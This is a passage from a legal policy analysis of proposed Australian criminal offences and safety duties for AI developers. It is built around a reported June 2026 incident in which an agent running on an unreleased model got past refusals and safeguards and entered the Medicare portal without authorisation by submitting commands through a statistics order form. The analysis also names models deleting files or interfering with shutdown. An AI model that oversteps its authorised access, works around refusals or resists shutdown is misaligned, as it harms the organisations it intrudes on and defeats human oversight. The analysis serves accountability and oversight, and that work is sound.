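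Under the Code, a failure to act counts as conduct, and conduct requires intention by default. If the offence were drafted only as "failing to take reasonable steps", the prosecution might therefore have to prove that the company *meant* not to take them, which would bring back the problem the offence was supposed to solve.

Parliament can avoid this by requiring negligence or applying strict or absolute liability. A negligence offence would cover only the worst developers, because the Code sets a high bar for negligence. Strict liability with a reasonable-steps test would also cover ordinary carelessness. The Attorney-General's Department prefers absolute liability for modern slavery and thinks strict liability would give companies little extra protection. A company relying on the defence of reasonable mistake would also have to prove due diligence, which is much the same as proving reasonable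 steps.

The other rule, in section 10.1, can excuse a defendant from a strict or absolute liability offence when a "non-human act or event" outside its control brought about a physical element, and nobody could reasonably have expected the defendant to guard against it. The usual example would be a flood or a wild animal, but an act by an AI agent is also non-human, and a developer would say that a rogue agent was outside its control by definition. The defendant has only an evidential burden under this section, so even if Parliament made companies prove that they took reasonable steps, they might use section 10.1 to avoid most of that burden. In section 70.5A, Parliament stopped companies from using this excuse for the acts of associates, and an AI offence would need a similar provision for models.

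Companies would also want to know in advance what counts as reasonable. In the slavery proposal, the minister would publish guidance, and evidence that a company had followed it could help in court. The department does not want a checklist, because the right precautions depend on a company's size and the work it does. It also proposes to wait 12 to 18 months before the slavery offence begins, so that companies can prepare. If Parliament passed an AI offence in the first half of 2027 with the same delay, the AI offence would start in 2028.

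### The June incident under a hypothetical offence

A new offence would not ordinarily apply to conduct in June 2026, but the incident is a useful test of how one might work. Under a simple version, a company would be guilty if an AI model it developed gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent such access. OpenAI developed the model and has admitted that the access was not authorised, so the dispute would be about whether it had taken reasonable steps.

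**Limits on internet access.** Disconnecting the computer, as Toby Walsh suggested, would have prevented the breach, but the agent's task was to research medical spending, and it could not have searched for current figures offline. OpenAI could have given it saved copies of web pages instead. If the run was only an exercise, as the company's description suggests, saved copies might have worked just as well, and OpenAI's failure to use them would be harder to excuse.

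A filter on what the agent sent would have been more useful than a list of approved websites. According to OpenAI's email, the agent submitted commands through a page meant for ordering statistics, and software can check a form for text that looks like code before sending it. An expert would have to say whether a filter would have recognised these commands, and how often it would have blocked harmless requests. Such a list would probably not have helped, because the Medicare portal publishes statistics on medical spending and anyone drawing up a list of websites for this task might have included it.

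Nobody can read billions of runs, but a monitoring program can stop an agent that keeps trying to get past refusals and alert a person. The agent failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare before it turned to Medicare. Stopping it at that point would have prevented the Medicare access. The access took place between about 11 a.m. and noon on a Thursday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so an alert would have arrived during working hours.

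OpenAI has since promised to add monitoring during training. A prosecutor would say this shows that such monitoring was possible all along. The company could answer that people often improve a system after an accident, and that doing so doesn't prove the old system was unreasonable. Records of the monitoring OpenAI already used for its public products, and of what extending it to training would have cost, would be better evidence than the promise.

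A review of old runs could have prevented the June access only if it took place before June. The attacks on other websites in May are therefore important, because even a review of a small sample might have found them. The Hugging Face incident came too late, since OpenAI reported it on 21 July, more than a month after the Medicare access, according to Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*. That incident is relevant to how quickly the company should have found and disclosed its earlier incidents, but this offence would not punish delay in disclosure.

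OpenAI would point to the high cost of its later search. That is a reasonable argument against examining every run before each new experiment, but a much weaker one against checking a sample or searching only for runs in which a website had refused an agent's requests.

Accounts also differ on what precautions were in place. Information Age reported that the model ran without the safeguards usual in public products. CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) says the model bypassed safeguards during training. Both may be true if OpenAI had removed some protections and kept others. OpenAI would have a good argument that it had taken reasonable steps if the agent defeated a serious safeguard, but the prosecution's case would be strong if the company had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the intrusion.

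Investigators could answer most of these questions from the agent's logs, the settings for the run, any alerts and any internal risk assessment. OpenAI holds nearly all of that material. Police could seek it in a criminal investigation, but Finance.ua reports that they told Parliament they had not opened one and had received no formal crime report over Medicare. On the public evidence, the lack of effective monitoring is the prosecution's best point. It might be enough if OpenAI had to prove that its precautions were reasonable. If the prosecution had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that they were unreasonable, it would need to see the records.

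### Whether the offence would punish companies for bad luck

Avinash Singh, principal lawyer at Astor Legal, questions whether criminal law suits cases where a company may not have been able to predict what its AI would do. Taylor (2026) reports in *Humans or robots?* that Singh sees a gap in the present law where AI causes harm "without human intent or negligence", and expects the new offence to fill it. Michael Duffy, an associate professor at Monash University, welcomed the government's interest in the problem but told Dynamic Business that it would be difficult to prove fault and work out whether a harm was foreseeable.

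The worry is partly that it would be unfair to convict a company that could not have known what its model would do, because it made no blameworthy choice. It is also that a penalty cannot deter harm that nobody foresaw. PM&C's own finding that advanced AI is difficult to predict makes the objection harder for the government to dismiss.

The reply is that the offence would punish developers for failing to take precautions, not for failing to predict what an agent would do. A demolition company cannot predict where each brick will land, but it knows that bricks fall, so it fences off the street. A developer likewise may not know which run will go wrong or which website the agent will enter, but it can limit what agents are able to reach and stop them when they start to attack something. The less predictable a model is, the more reason there is to take these precautions.

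This reply is convincing for intrusions like the one in June, at least future ones. Agents are now known to break into computers, as the incidents in the Vienna database show, though some of those happened after June. The reply also shows that the offence would fill only part of Singh's gap. Under Recommendation 8, a company that took every reasonable step would be innocent even if its model still caused harm. The offence would mainly reach companies whose carelessness is not serious enough to be the "great falling short" that criminal negligence requires, or whose conduct no existing crime of negligence covers.

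The reply is less convincing for a new kind of harm. After an incident, somebody can nearly always name a precaution that would have prevented it, and a jury may think that precaution was obvious even if it was not obvious beforehand. Section 70.5A concerns procedures against bribery, which companies have understood for decades. AI developers have no comparable experience, and their methods are changing quickly. Parliament could reduce the risk of hindsight by telling courts to judge a company only by what it knew or should have known at the time.

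The developers could also help to set the standard. In *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, Ciaran Martin (2026), the former British cyber security chief, asks the leading AI companies to propose an "operationally and technically realistic framework for legal accountability" for their agents. He accepts that many of their leaders are acting in good faith, but criticises the companies for leaving others to deal with the consequences of their products. The companies know most about which precautions work, but they also have an interest in a standard they already meet, so a court or regulator would need independent experts to check it.

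The objection is strongest where no available precaution is good enough. A developer might limit its agent's access, monitor every run and still be unable to keep the risk of serious harm low. The prosecution could then argue that the only reasonable step was not to run the model. That would turn an offence about precautions into a ban on some kinds of AI research, and a jury would apply the ban only after the research had taken place. If Parliament intends such a ban, it should include it explicitly in the statute.

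## Criminal penalties for breaking the new safety rules, and their effect on incident reporting

The other option in Recommendation 8 is criminal penalties for egregious non-compliance with rules that companies could read in advance. These penalties could apply whether or not a model had harmed anyone. Under food safety law, similarly, a restaurant can be guilty of storing meat at a dangerous temperature even if no customer has fallen ill.

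Breaches of the new safety rules would be easier to prosecute than hacking under section 478.1, because people decide whether to assess a risk, let in an outside tester or report an incident, and their emails may show what they knew. But one of the proposed duties would require companies to report their own failures to the government, and the threat of prosecution discourages them from doing so.

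### The six proposed duties

The duties would apply to frontier AI companies, which the government defines as the developers of the most technologically advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Both So and Bot Mutiny list the six duties. The breaches in the right-hand column are illustrations, since no draft law exists.

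| Proposed duty | What a serious breach might look like |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Switching off the monitoring of agents in training to save money |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Running a model unchanged after tests showed that it attacks websites |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | Keeping a known intrusion secret |
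| Allow independent evaluation of models | Giving the evaluators a tamer model than the one in use |
| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Publishing procedures that staff do not follow |
| Respond to updated standards and rules | Ignoring a new rule long after it took effect |

The words "every stage of development" are important because the agent that entered the Medicare portal ran on an unreleased model during training and evaluation, so a duty limited to products on sale would not have covered it. The legislation would also have to specify whether a company that sells its products in Australia owes these duties when it runs experiments overseas.

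Accounts differ on what companies would have to report. Information Age and So refer to cybersecurity incidents, while Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and Bot Mutiny refer simply to incidents. Recommendation 3 goes beyond cybersecurity because it covers "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents involving agents. Under a duty limited to cybersecurity, a developer might not have to report that a model had deleted the developer's own files or interfered with a shutdown command. A court can't fairly convict a company of failing to report unless the company knows which duty applies.

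The planned regulator would enforce the duties. Information Age reports that the AI Safety Institute, part of the federal industry department, would carry out the independent assessments. The regulator could then use the institute's findings as evidence. According to So, the regulator could "set heavy penalties", but under the Australian Constitution only a court can convict a company of a federal crime. The regulator would probably issue notices itself, ask a court for civil penalties, and refer suspected crimes to federal prosecutors.

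Two groups of officials would have to agree on which breaches become crimes. The Attorney-General's Department is considering the criminal law, while a new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department is drafting the AI Standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. If the Office of AI words the duties broadly so that they still apply as the technology changes, the duties may be too vague to support a criminal charge. A regulator could discuss with a company how to meet a duty such as "manage serious risks", but a jury would need to know what the company had to do and by when.

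### From a warning to a prosecution under the Privacy Act

Australian regulators usually try persuasion first and keep prosecution for the worst cases. The Privacy Act 1988, for example, imposes duties to protect information and report breaches, and makes repeated defiance a crime.

If a hacker steals customers' health records from a company, the Australian Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, can give advice, investigate, or accept an enforceable undertaking, which is a written promise that a court can make the company keep. For some lesser failings, such as a defective privacy policy, the Commissioner can issue a compliance notice telling the company what to fix, or an infringement notice, which the company can pay to avoid going to court, like a parking ticket.

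The Commissioner can also ask a court for a civil penalty. At the current value of a penalty unit, the maximum for a company is $364,000 for the lesser failings and $3.64 million for an ordinary interference with someone's privacy. For a serious interference, the maximum is $50 million or three times the benefit the company gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot value the benefit, the maximum is $50 million or 30% of the company's turnover connected with Australia during the breach, whichever is greater.

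The Act's largest financial penalties are civil, and its criminal penalties cover a narrower range of conduct. A company that refuses to give the Commissioner information it must provide faces a civil penalty of up to 300 penalty units, or $109,200. If its refusals amount to a system of conduct or a pattern of behaviour, it commits a crime. The maximum fine is the same, but a prosecution must meet a higher standard of proof and a conviction carries stigma.

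Court cases under the Act can take years. In February 2022, hackers stole data on more than 223,000 people from a business owned by Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company. The Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay $5.8 million in October 2025, which was the first civil penalty under the Act. AI companies release several generations of models in that time. An AI regulator would therefore need to be able to skip the early steps when a danger is serious, and to order a company to stop running a model while the case continues.

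### What "egregious" could mean

A criminal statute would have to replace the policy term "egregious" with elements that a prosecutor can prove, most obviously that the breach was deliberate, repeated, concealed or dangerous.

A company might break a rule deliberately, for example by locking evaluators out when it knows an evaluation is due. Prosecutors could prove the guilty mind of the manager who gave the order, so the dispute over whether a company can have intentions that none of its people has would not arise. Ignorance of the rule would generally be no defence. But some deliberate breaches are trivial and endanger nobody, such as publishing a safety framework a week late to avoid a clash with a product launch.

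Criminal penalties could apply only to repeated breaches. Records make a pattern easy to prove, and a company that has already been warned cannot plausibly claim a misunderstanding. The Privacy Act uses this test for its crime of withholding information. The test works less well when the first breach could be disastrous. Parliament would also have to specify how to count breaches when one faulty setting affects thousands of runs, since the company made a single mistake but the agents may have misbehaved many times.

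The Criminal Code already makes it an offence to knowingly give the federal government false or misleading information, including information that is misleading because something was left out. A company that sends the regulator a doctored report might therefore commit a crime today. But the offence does not cover failing to report at all, so punishing that depends on a reporting duty that Parliament has not yet created.

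Danger is the hardest of these to define. Courts that apply workplace safety law have long dealt with unguarded machines and unstable trenches, but PM&C accepts that even the developers of advanced AI do not fully know its risks. If nothing had gone wrong, a prosecutor would need an expert to explain how dangerous a missing safeguard was.

A workable definition would probably combine some of these elements. Parliament could require a serious risk and proof that the company knew of it or was reckless about it, and could make deliberate concealment a separate crime. Recklessness would cover the managers who read a warning about their agents and approved the next run anyway, which was probably not enough to convict them under section 478.1.

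OpenAI would probably not have been guilty of the risk offence in June, because no public evidence shows that anyone there knew its agents were attacking websites. Its silence after it discovered the intrusion in August is harder to excuse. Jason Kwon explained the silence as a delay to establish the facts. That would be different from hiding an incident, but a court would want to see the internal messages before accepting his explanation.

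### Whether any fine is large enough

Toby Walsh cited experience to support his claim that it is almost impossible to fine AI companies enough. "We've tried fining them, and we're not the only ones," he told the Guardian, according to Bot Mutiny.

He is right about fixed fines at the level of the hacking offence, but his argument is weaker against fines that grow with a company's sales. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026 and can use it only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

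A company with worldwide sales of $20 billion a year, including $400 million in Australia, would face the maximum fines below under four existing laws. This assumes that no court could put a value on what the company gained and that the privacy breach lasted a year.

| Law | How it sets the maximum | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal Code, section 478.1, in June 2026 | Fixed | $198,000 |
| Privacy Act, serious interference | 30% of Australian turnover, or $50 million if higher | $120 million |
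| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | $600 million |
| Criminal Code, section 70.5A, foreign bribery | 10% of worldwide turnover, or $36.4 million if higher | $2 billion |

The choice between worldwide and Australian turnover matters more than the percentage. Australia is a small part of a large AI company's business, so the Privacy Act's 30% of Australian turnover produces a much smaller fine than the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. Turnover is also a poor measure of some developers' wealth. A company that has raised billions from investors but not yet sold anything would face only the fixed amount, even if it was training one of the most capable models in the world.

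Walsh still has a point about the larger fines. Three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales. If breaking a rule lets a company release a model a month before its rivals, the extra revenue could exceed the fine. The company would also consider the chance of being caught. If the authorities discover one breach in ten, a fine of $600 million averages $60 million per breach, or roughly one day's sales.

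Parliament could make the fines large enough for these companies by raising the percentage. But Australia might not be able to collect a very large fine from a company with few assets in the country, and the company might prefer to leave. Calling the fine criminal would solve neither problem, but it would add a conviction, which can damage a company that sells to governments.

An order to stop might deter a company more than either kind of fine. EconoTimes describes the six duties as applying to companies that want to operate in Australia, which suggests that Parliament could make compliance a condition of doing business there. The European Commission already has a similar power to restrict a model's access to the EU market. Losing Australian customers would hurt a large developer less than losing European ones, but the loss would continue until the company complied, whereas it would pay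 a fine only once.

### What the law protects when a company reports an incident

Recommendation 4 is that the government explore ways to support timely reporting of AI incidents and near misses. It suggests protecting disclosures by AI developers and others with rules "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". Those protections restrict how the government can use information that a company gives it about a cyber incident.

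The Cyber Security Act 2024 is the main example of a law that limits how the government can use what businesses report about cyber incidents. A business affected by an incident can voluntarily give information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the official who leads the government's response to major incidents. The Coordinator, and agencies the Coordinator shares it with, can use the information to help the business, advise ministers and reduce the danger to others, but generally not to investigate or punish the business for breaking a civil rule. A companion law puts a similar limit on the Australian Signals Directorate.

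The protection is weaker for crimes, because the Act lets agencies use the information to investigate them. But a separate evidence rule stops prosecutors from using the information itself against the business in court, except for offences such as giving false information.

| What the authorities may do | Civil breach by the business | Crime by the business |
|---|---|---|
| Use the protected information to investigate | Generally no | Yes |
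| Put the protected information before a court | Generally no | Generally no |
| Obtain the same facts by other legal means | Yes | Yes |

If a business tells the Coordinator which server a hacker entered and when, and the police suspect the business itself of a crime, they cannot show the jury what it told the Coordinator. But they can use that information to decide which logs to look for, get a warrant for those logs, and show them to the jury. The rule on evidence therefore gives limited protection to a company whose own records contain the proof.

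Because of this exception, new criminal penalties under Recommendation 8 could weaken the protection that Recommendation 4 is meant to provide. Agencies could not use a protected report to investigate poor security controls if these were only a civil breach, but the police could use it as a lead if an egregious failure to maintain controls were also a crime. The company would have to decide whether to report before it knew whether anyone would call its failure egregious. If Parliament copied the existing protections without changing the exception for crimes, they would help least in the most serious cases, which the government most needs to hear about.

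If Parliament required companies that develop AI to report incidents, prosecutors could use those reports against them unless the law said otherwise. In 1993, in a case about the oil company Caltex, the High Court decided that companies do not have the privilege against self-incrimination, which often lets people refuse to hand over evidence of their own crimes.

However, a law can require businesses to report incidents and also protect those that do. Under the Cyber Security Act, most businesses with an annual turnover above $3 million must report a ransomware payment within 72 hours. The Act limits the use of these reports in much the same way as it limits the use of information given voluntarily. The government could combine Recommendations 3 and 4 in the same way.

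### Whether the existing protection covered OpenAI

OpenAI probably had no limited use protection when it told Services Australia about the intrusion. The scheme for voluntary information was written for organisations affected by an incident, usually the victims. Here the victim was Services Australia, and OpenAI's software had caused the incident. OpenAI also wrote to the agency's inbox for security tip-offs, but the protection covers information given to the Coordinator or, under the companion law, to the Signals Directorate.

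Even if its report had been protected, the company could still have faced a criminal investigation, because section 478.1 creates a criminal offence. Its email was also unusually useful to an investigator, because it described what the model had done on the server, which showed which logs to demand.

An AI version of the protection would have to cover the company whose model caused the incident, as well as the victim. The reviewers seem to have recognised this, since Recommendation 4 uses the words "AI developers and others". They may also have had operators in mind, because a hospital that runs an agent might notice a problem before the developer does.

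### Whether the threat of prosecution would have brought an earlier report

In the June incident, OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. A threat of prosecution could have affected these two delays differently.

If a 72-hour reporting limit had begun when OpenAI's security team documented the intrusion, the government would have known by 15 August, about 57 days after the access and 26 days earlier than it did. A deadline that starts when the company knows of an intrusion could not have shortened the 54 days before the team documented it. Such a deadline also gives a company a reason not to check its logs, because it has to report only what it finds.

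The threat of prosecution for the incident itself would add to that reason. A company that searches its old runs may find proof of its own offences. Its managers also learn of the danger, so a later breach is more likely to count as reckless. OpenAI searched billions of runs at great expense, and a cautious lawyer might have advised against it. To counter this, Parliament would need to require companies to monitor agents and review their logs, which could be part of the proposed duty to maintain security controls.

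Simple arithmetic shows what a company faces once it has found an incident. Call the penalty for the incident *F*, the extra penalty for hiding it *C*, and the chance that the authorities would find out anyway *q*. A company that reports pays *F*. A company that stays silent pays *F* + *C* if the authorities find out, so silence costs it *q*(*F* + *C*) on average. If penalties are all it cares about, it will report only if:

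*F* < *q*(*F* + *C*), or equivalently *C* > *F*(1 − *q*)/*q*

Suppose the penalty for an incident is $10 million and an unreported incident has a 50% chance of being discovered. Reporting is then cheaper on average if the extra penalty for failing to report is more than $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the extra penalty must be more than $190 million. Halving the incident penalty for companies that report would lower this threshold to $90 million. If companies that reported paid nothing for the incident, even a small penalty for failing to report would be enough.

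The chance of discovery in June was low but not zero. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have noticed the intrusion, but OpenAI's staff could have talked, outside researchers were studying its agents' activity, and the company was notifying other organisations around the world, so leaving out Australia would have been awkward. Companies also care about their reputation and their relations with governments, and some of their staff will want to do the right thing. The arithmetic leaves out all of this, so it probably exaggerates how often companies would stay silent.

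OpenAI reported the intrusion even though the hacking offence already existed. This is only weak evidence that criminal law does not stop companies from coming forward, because the maximum fine was small and the offence is poorly suited to AI agents. The report itself does not suggest much fear of prosecution either. Bot Mutiny describes it as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox, and cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write it. A company facing a $600 million fine would have had lawyers review the wording closely.

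A heavy criminal penalty for the incident would therefore probably have made the report later and less detailed, or possibly prevented it altogether, while a penalty for delay would probably have made it earlier. OpenAI evidently finds a deadline acceptable, since Kwon welcomed the idea of mandatory reporting.

### Punishing late reporting or the incident itself

Late reporting is much easier to prove than poor safeguards. A court needs to know when the company learned of the incident and when it told the government, which dated messages usually show. It does not need an expert on how AI agents behave. The main dispute would be over when the company knew of the incident rather than only suspected it. A company could say that an analyst's first note was a guess or, as OpenAI did, that it needed time to establish the facts.

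A two-stage report would remove most of that excuse. The company would send a short notice within a few days of finding a probable incident and a full account later. Operators of critical infrastructure in Australia already have to report a cyber incident with a significant impact within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. The government would need somewhere to receive the notices, because Services Australia took almost 36 hours to read the one OpenAI sent.

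A penalty for late reporting does not make agents safer, because a company could run its agents carelessly and still comply by reporting every break-in on time. Penalties for the incident itself, or for the poor safeguards that allowed it, give the company a reason to prevent another, but they are harder to apply and also give it a reason not to report incidents.

In the Australian Clinical Labs case, the Federal Court imposed $5.8 million in penalties: $4.2 million for failing to protect the data, $800,000 for failing to assess the breach properly, and $800,000 for failing to tell the Commissioner soon enough. These proportions reflect what that company did and the law at the time. They would be risky as a model for AI, because the authorities are less likely to discover an AI incident by themselves and companies therefore have more to gain by staying silent.

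Civil penalties would make more sense for poor safeguards, with reductions for companies that report promptly. Criminal penalties would be kept for companies that knowingly hide an incident or lie about it. The limited use protection would then work as intended, because most of what an honest company reported would concern civil breaches. Reckless conduct that put people in serious danger could remain a crime even if the company reported it, though companies would then have some reason to stay silent again.

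Walsh might object that rich companies would use the reporting system to escape punishment. The rule on evidence partly answers this objection because it protects only the report, so investigators could still prove the same facts from other sources. Parliament could also withdraw the protection from companies that repeatedly report the same failure without fixing it.

Australian aviation law has used limits of this kind for years. A licence holder who breaks certain safety rules and reports it within ten days can avoid some penalties, but only once in five years, and not if the breach was deliberate or contributed to an accident. A similar scheme for AI would suit the near misses in Recommendation 4. If such a scheme had existed in May, and OpenAI had noticed its agents attacking other websites that month, it could have reported the attacks at little legal risk before an agent reached the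 Medicare portal.

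## Who could be charged: developers, operators, users and company officers

Recommendation 8 describes only one possible defendant for the failure-to-prevent offence, a company responsible for developing the model. It does not mention a separate operator, a user or the company's directors. The June incident is little help in deciding whether to add them, because OpenAI trained the model, chose its task and ran it.

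Most businesses that use agents buy access to a developer's model, connect it to their own systems and let staff or customers give it instructions. Angela Colantuono, who runs SAP in Australia and New Zealand, told Dynamic Business that the new safety framework would have most practical effect on "the AI already running inside Australian businesses and government agencies". SAP sells software to those organisations, so she has an interest in the subject. But if she is right about where Australians use AI, the law on operators will affect far more companies than the law on developers.

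The table shows how current law and the published proposal would apply to four cases, assuming that an agent gets into restricted data without permission, that Parliament counts this as harm, and that nobody took reasonable steps to prevent it.

| Case | Hacking offence, section 478.1 | Failure-to-prevent offence, as Recommendation 8 describes it |
|---|---|---|
| A developer runs its own model internally | Covers the developer only if it intended the access and knew it had no permission | Clearly covers the developer |
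| An Australian business runs an agent on another company's model | Covers either company only if it had the same intention and knowledge | Clearly covers the developer, but probably not the business |
| Someone modifies an open-weight model and releases it | Does not usually cover the person who released it | May cover the original developer or a company that made the changes, but not an individual |
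| A user tells an agent to break in | Clearly covers the user | May cover the developer, but not the user |

### A developer that runs its own model

OpenAI's position in June was the simplest of the four. Under section 478.1, a prosecutor would have to prove the company's intention and knowledge, which is difficult if the break-in surprised everyone who worked there. The proposed offence would remove that difficulty. It would also apply to a model the company had never released, because the wording depends on who developed the model, not who sold it.

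The wording of the new offence would cover only the developer, even if someone else were testing the model. One of the six proposed safety duties would require companies to allow independent evaluation, and the evaluators would choose the tasks and tools. If an agent escaped from the evaluators' computers and entered a hospital's server, the developer could argue that it had taken reasonable steps by warning them about the model's behaviour. The evaluators would face no charge under the new offence, even if they had ignored the warning.

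### An Australian business that uses another company's model

In a hypothetical case, a plumbing wholesaler in Brisbane pays an American developer for access to a model and has an agent collect competitors' prices every night. One competitor shows its trade prices only to customers with an account. The agent finds a flaw in the login page and uses it to copy those prices.

Both companies may have caused the access under section 478.1, because more than one person can contribute substantially to the same event. The developer made the model, and the wholesaler gave it the task and ran it. But neither company is guilty if nobody at either one intended the access or knew about it.

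The wholesaler's sales manager could become guilty later if he reads the results, realises that the prices come from behind a login page and keeps the agent running to get more. From then on, he would intend the access and know that he has no right to it. The wholesaler may be guilty too if he is senior enough to represent its policy. The developer may never have seen any of these runs.

The proposed offence would reverse the two companies' positions if nobody at the wholesaler had noticed. It would cover the developer, but the wholesaler could say that it had built an agent rather than developed a model. Connecting a model to a web browser and writing its instructions does not change the model itself.

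A prosecutor would have a better argument if the wholesaler had trained the model further on its own sales records. The wholesaler could then be partly responsible for developing the model, even if the extra training had nothing to do with the break-in. But the offence might not cover a business that gave an unmodified model the passwords to its whole network and left it unsupervised. Limiting the offence to operators who train a model further would therefore exclude some of the most dangerous decisions that operators make.

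As the government has described it, the other option in Recommendation 8 would not fill this gap, because its safety duties are for frontier AI companies. The competitor could sue the wholesaler for compensation, but a careless operator would face neither of the new criminal penalties.

### Someone who modifies and releases an open-weight model

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer cannot monitor these copies or switch them off.

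Suppose a student in Melbourne downloads such a model, trains it to stop refusing requests for help with hacking, and publishes the result. Six months later, a stranger uses it to break into a hospital's server. The stranger is guilty of hacking, but it is less clear whether the student has committed a crime.

The closest offence is in section 478.4 of the Code. A person commits it by producing, supplying or obtaining data, intending that someone use it to commit, or help commit, one of the serious computer offences in Division 477. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Weights are data, so the section could apply if the student had offered the model to a ransomware gang. It does not cover a student who was merely careless about who might use the model, or someone who meant the model only for reading restricted data, because that offence is in Division 478.

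A prosecutor could instead charge the student with aiding the stranger's offence, but under section 11.2 the student must have intended to aid an offence. The prosecutor would argue that anyone who removes a model's safeguards against hacking knows that hackers will use the model. That argument is good if the student advertised the model on a criminal forum, but much weaker if the student published it with a research paper on how easily safeguards can be removed.

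Recommendation 8 refers to a company, so the proposed offence would not cover a student who modified a model alone. A start-up that made the same changes might count as a developer of the model, along with the company that first trained it.

The original developer would have to take nearly all of its reasonable steps before releasing the model. It could leave instructions for cyberattacks out of the training data, test how easily other people can remove the safeguards, or decide not to publish the weights. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists stronger safeguards for "irreversible release" among the gaps in AI regulation, separately from liability.

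If the original developer were liable for everything strangers did with its model, few companies would publish weights. Researchers would lose models they can examine closely, and businesses would lose models they can run without sending their data to another company. But a developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control, and should not be able to use that choice as its whole defence. A court could reasonably ask what the developer knew at release about how people would misuse the model, and whether it tested for that misuse.

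### A user who tells an agent to break in

A user is anyone who gives an agent instructions, whether or not someone else set it up. If a patient types a question to a hospital's billing agent, the patient is the user and the hospital is the operator.

Existing law deals well with a user who wants a break-in. If a man tells an agent to get his former wife's medical records from a clinic's server, he intends the access and knows that he is not entitled to it. He does not need to know how the agent will get in. If he plans to blackmail her with the records, he may also commit the more serious offence in section 477.1. He could be guilty of an attempt even if the model refuses, because the Code punishes conduct that is "more than merely preparatory". Sending the instruction was the last thing he had to do himself, although a court would decide on the facts whether it met that test.

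The developer is an accomplice only if it intended to help. Under the proposed offence it might be liable for carelessness, but Recommendation 8 refers to a model that "engages in harmful conduct", and it is unclear whether this includes a model following a criminal's instructions. The wording could cover this case, since the software carries out the intrusion whoever ordered it, but the reviewers were responding to an incident in which nobody had ordered an intrusion.

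English civil law offers a way to distinguish these cases. In July, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a statement on AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Taskforce is a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how the law applies to new technology. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the companies that built and deployed an AI system will probably not have to pay compensation if someone deliberately misuses it, unless the system was plainly dangerous. They probably will have to pay if the system causes harm on its own, unless nobody could have foreseen that harm.

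The statement is about compensation rather than crime, and it is not law, although Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements. The distinction would work in a criminal offence too. A developer would not be criminally liable whenever a customer found a way to misuse its product, but it might be liable for selling a model that broke into computers for anyone who asked.

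### Whether responsibility belongs with developers or operators

In its rapid review, PM&C gives one of the main arguments for making developers responsible, writing that "AI developers have the greatest visibility of their models' capabilities, behaviours and emerging risks." The Brisbane wholesaler cannot examine how the developer trained the model, and it sees only its own agent's mistakes. The developer can learn from thousands of customers and correct a fault for all of them at once.

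The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights made a similar argument on 14 September, shortly before Albanese announced the Medicare incident. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee objects that large technology companies have "far too much freedom" to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have less power and money, and are not best placed to spot risks or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to rest with whoever can best prevent the harm.

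According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of dividing civil liability for AI, with the law of negligence applying mostly where a contract does not settle the matter. A small customer usually has to accept a large developer's standard terms, which may leave the customer to pay for any damage. A contract cannot transfer criminal guilt, so if Parliament makes it a crime for developers to neglect precautions, they could be convicted whatever their terms of service say.

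The committee was mostly concerned with discrimination and privacy, in uses such as facial recognition and the profiling of prisoners. An AI agent that enters a server raises a different problem, because the developer often cannot tell whether the agent has permission. If a travel agency's AI agent logs in to a hotel's booking system, its permission depends on an agreement between the agency and the hotel that the developer has never seen.

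The operator also decides what the agent should do, which passwords it gets and whether anyone reads its logs. If the new offence covered only developers, operators would have less reason to be careful. Developers might respond by monitoring everything their customers' agents did, and customers such as hospitals and law firms would have good reason to resist that.

The committee's principle therefore supports making each company responsible for the precautions it controls, so responsibility would not always fall on the developer. In the Brisbane case, the developer would be responsible for a model that attacked login pages, and the wholesaler for ignoring a log full of failed logins. Each would try to blame the other, so investigators would need records from both.

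Under Australian workplace safety law, several companies on a building site can have a duty to deal with the same danger, each to the extent that it can influence or control the danger. None can use a contract to get rid of its duty. Parliament could copy that rule, but it would have to extend the offence beyond the company that developed the model.

### When directors and executives are personally liable now

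Under current federal criminal law, a prosecutor who charges a director over their company's crime has to show what the director did and what they intended or knew, because being a director does not in itself make someone guilty.

A chief executive who tells an engineer to send an agent into a rival's server is guilty of hacking, because she contributed substantially to the access, intended it and knew that she had no permission. An officer who helps the company commit an offence can also be guilty under section 11.2, which treats a person who aids or procures an offence as if they had committed it. But the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's text of the section requires that the company actually committed the offence and that the officer intended to help.

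An executive who only neglects a danger faces much less legal risk. If she approves another run after learning that the company's agents have broken into a database, she and the company have probably been only reckless. Section 478.1 requires more than recklessness, so there would be no crime for her to have helped commit.

Other laws are broader but don't cover an incident like this one. The Corporations Act 2001 requires directors to act with care and diligence, and courts have penalised some who exposed their companies to prosecution. But a failure of care alone leads only to civil penalties or a ban on managing companies. The duty also applies mainly to directors of Australian companies, so it would be more relevant to the wholesaler's directors than to OpenAI's.

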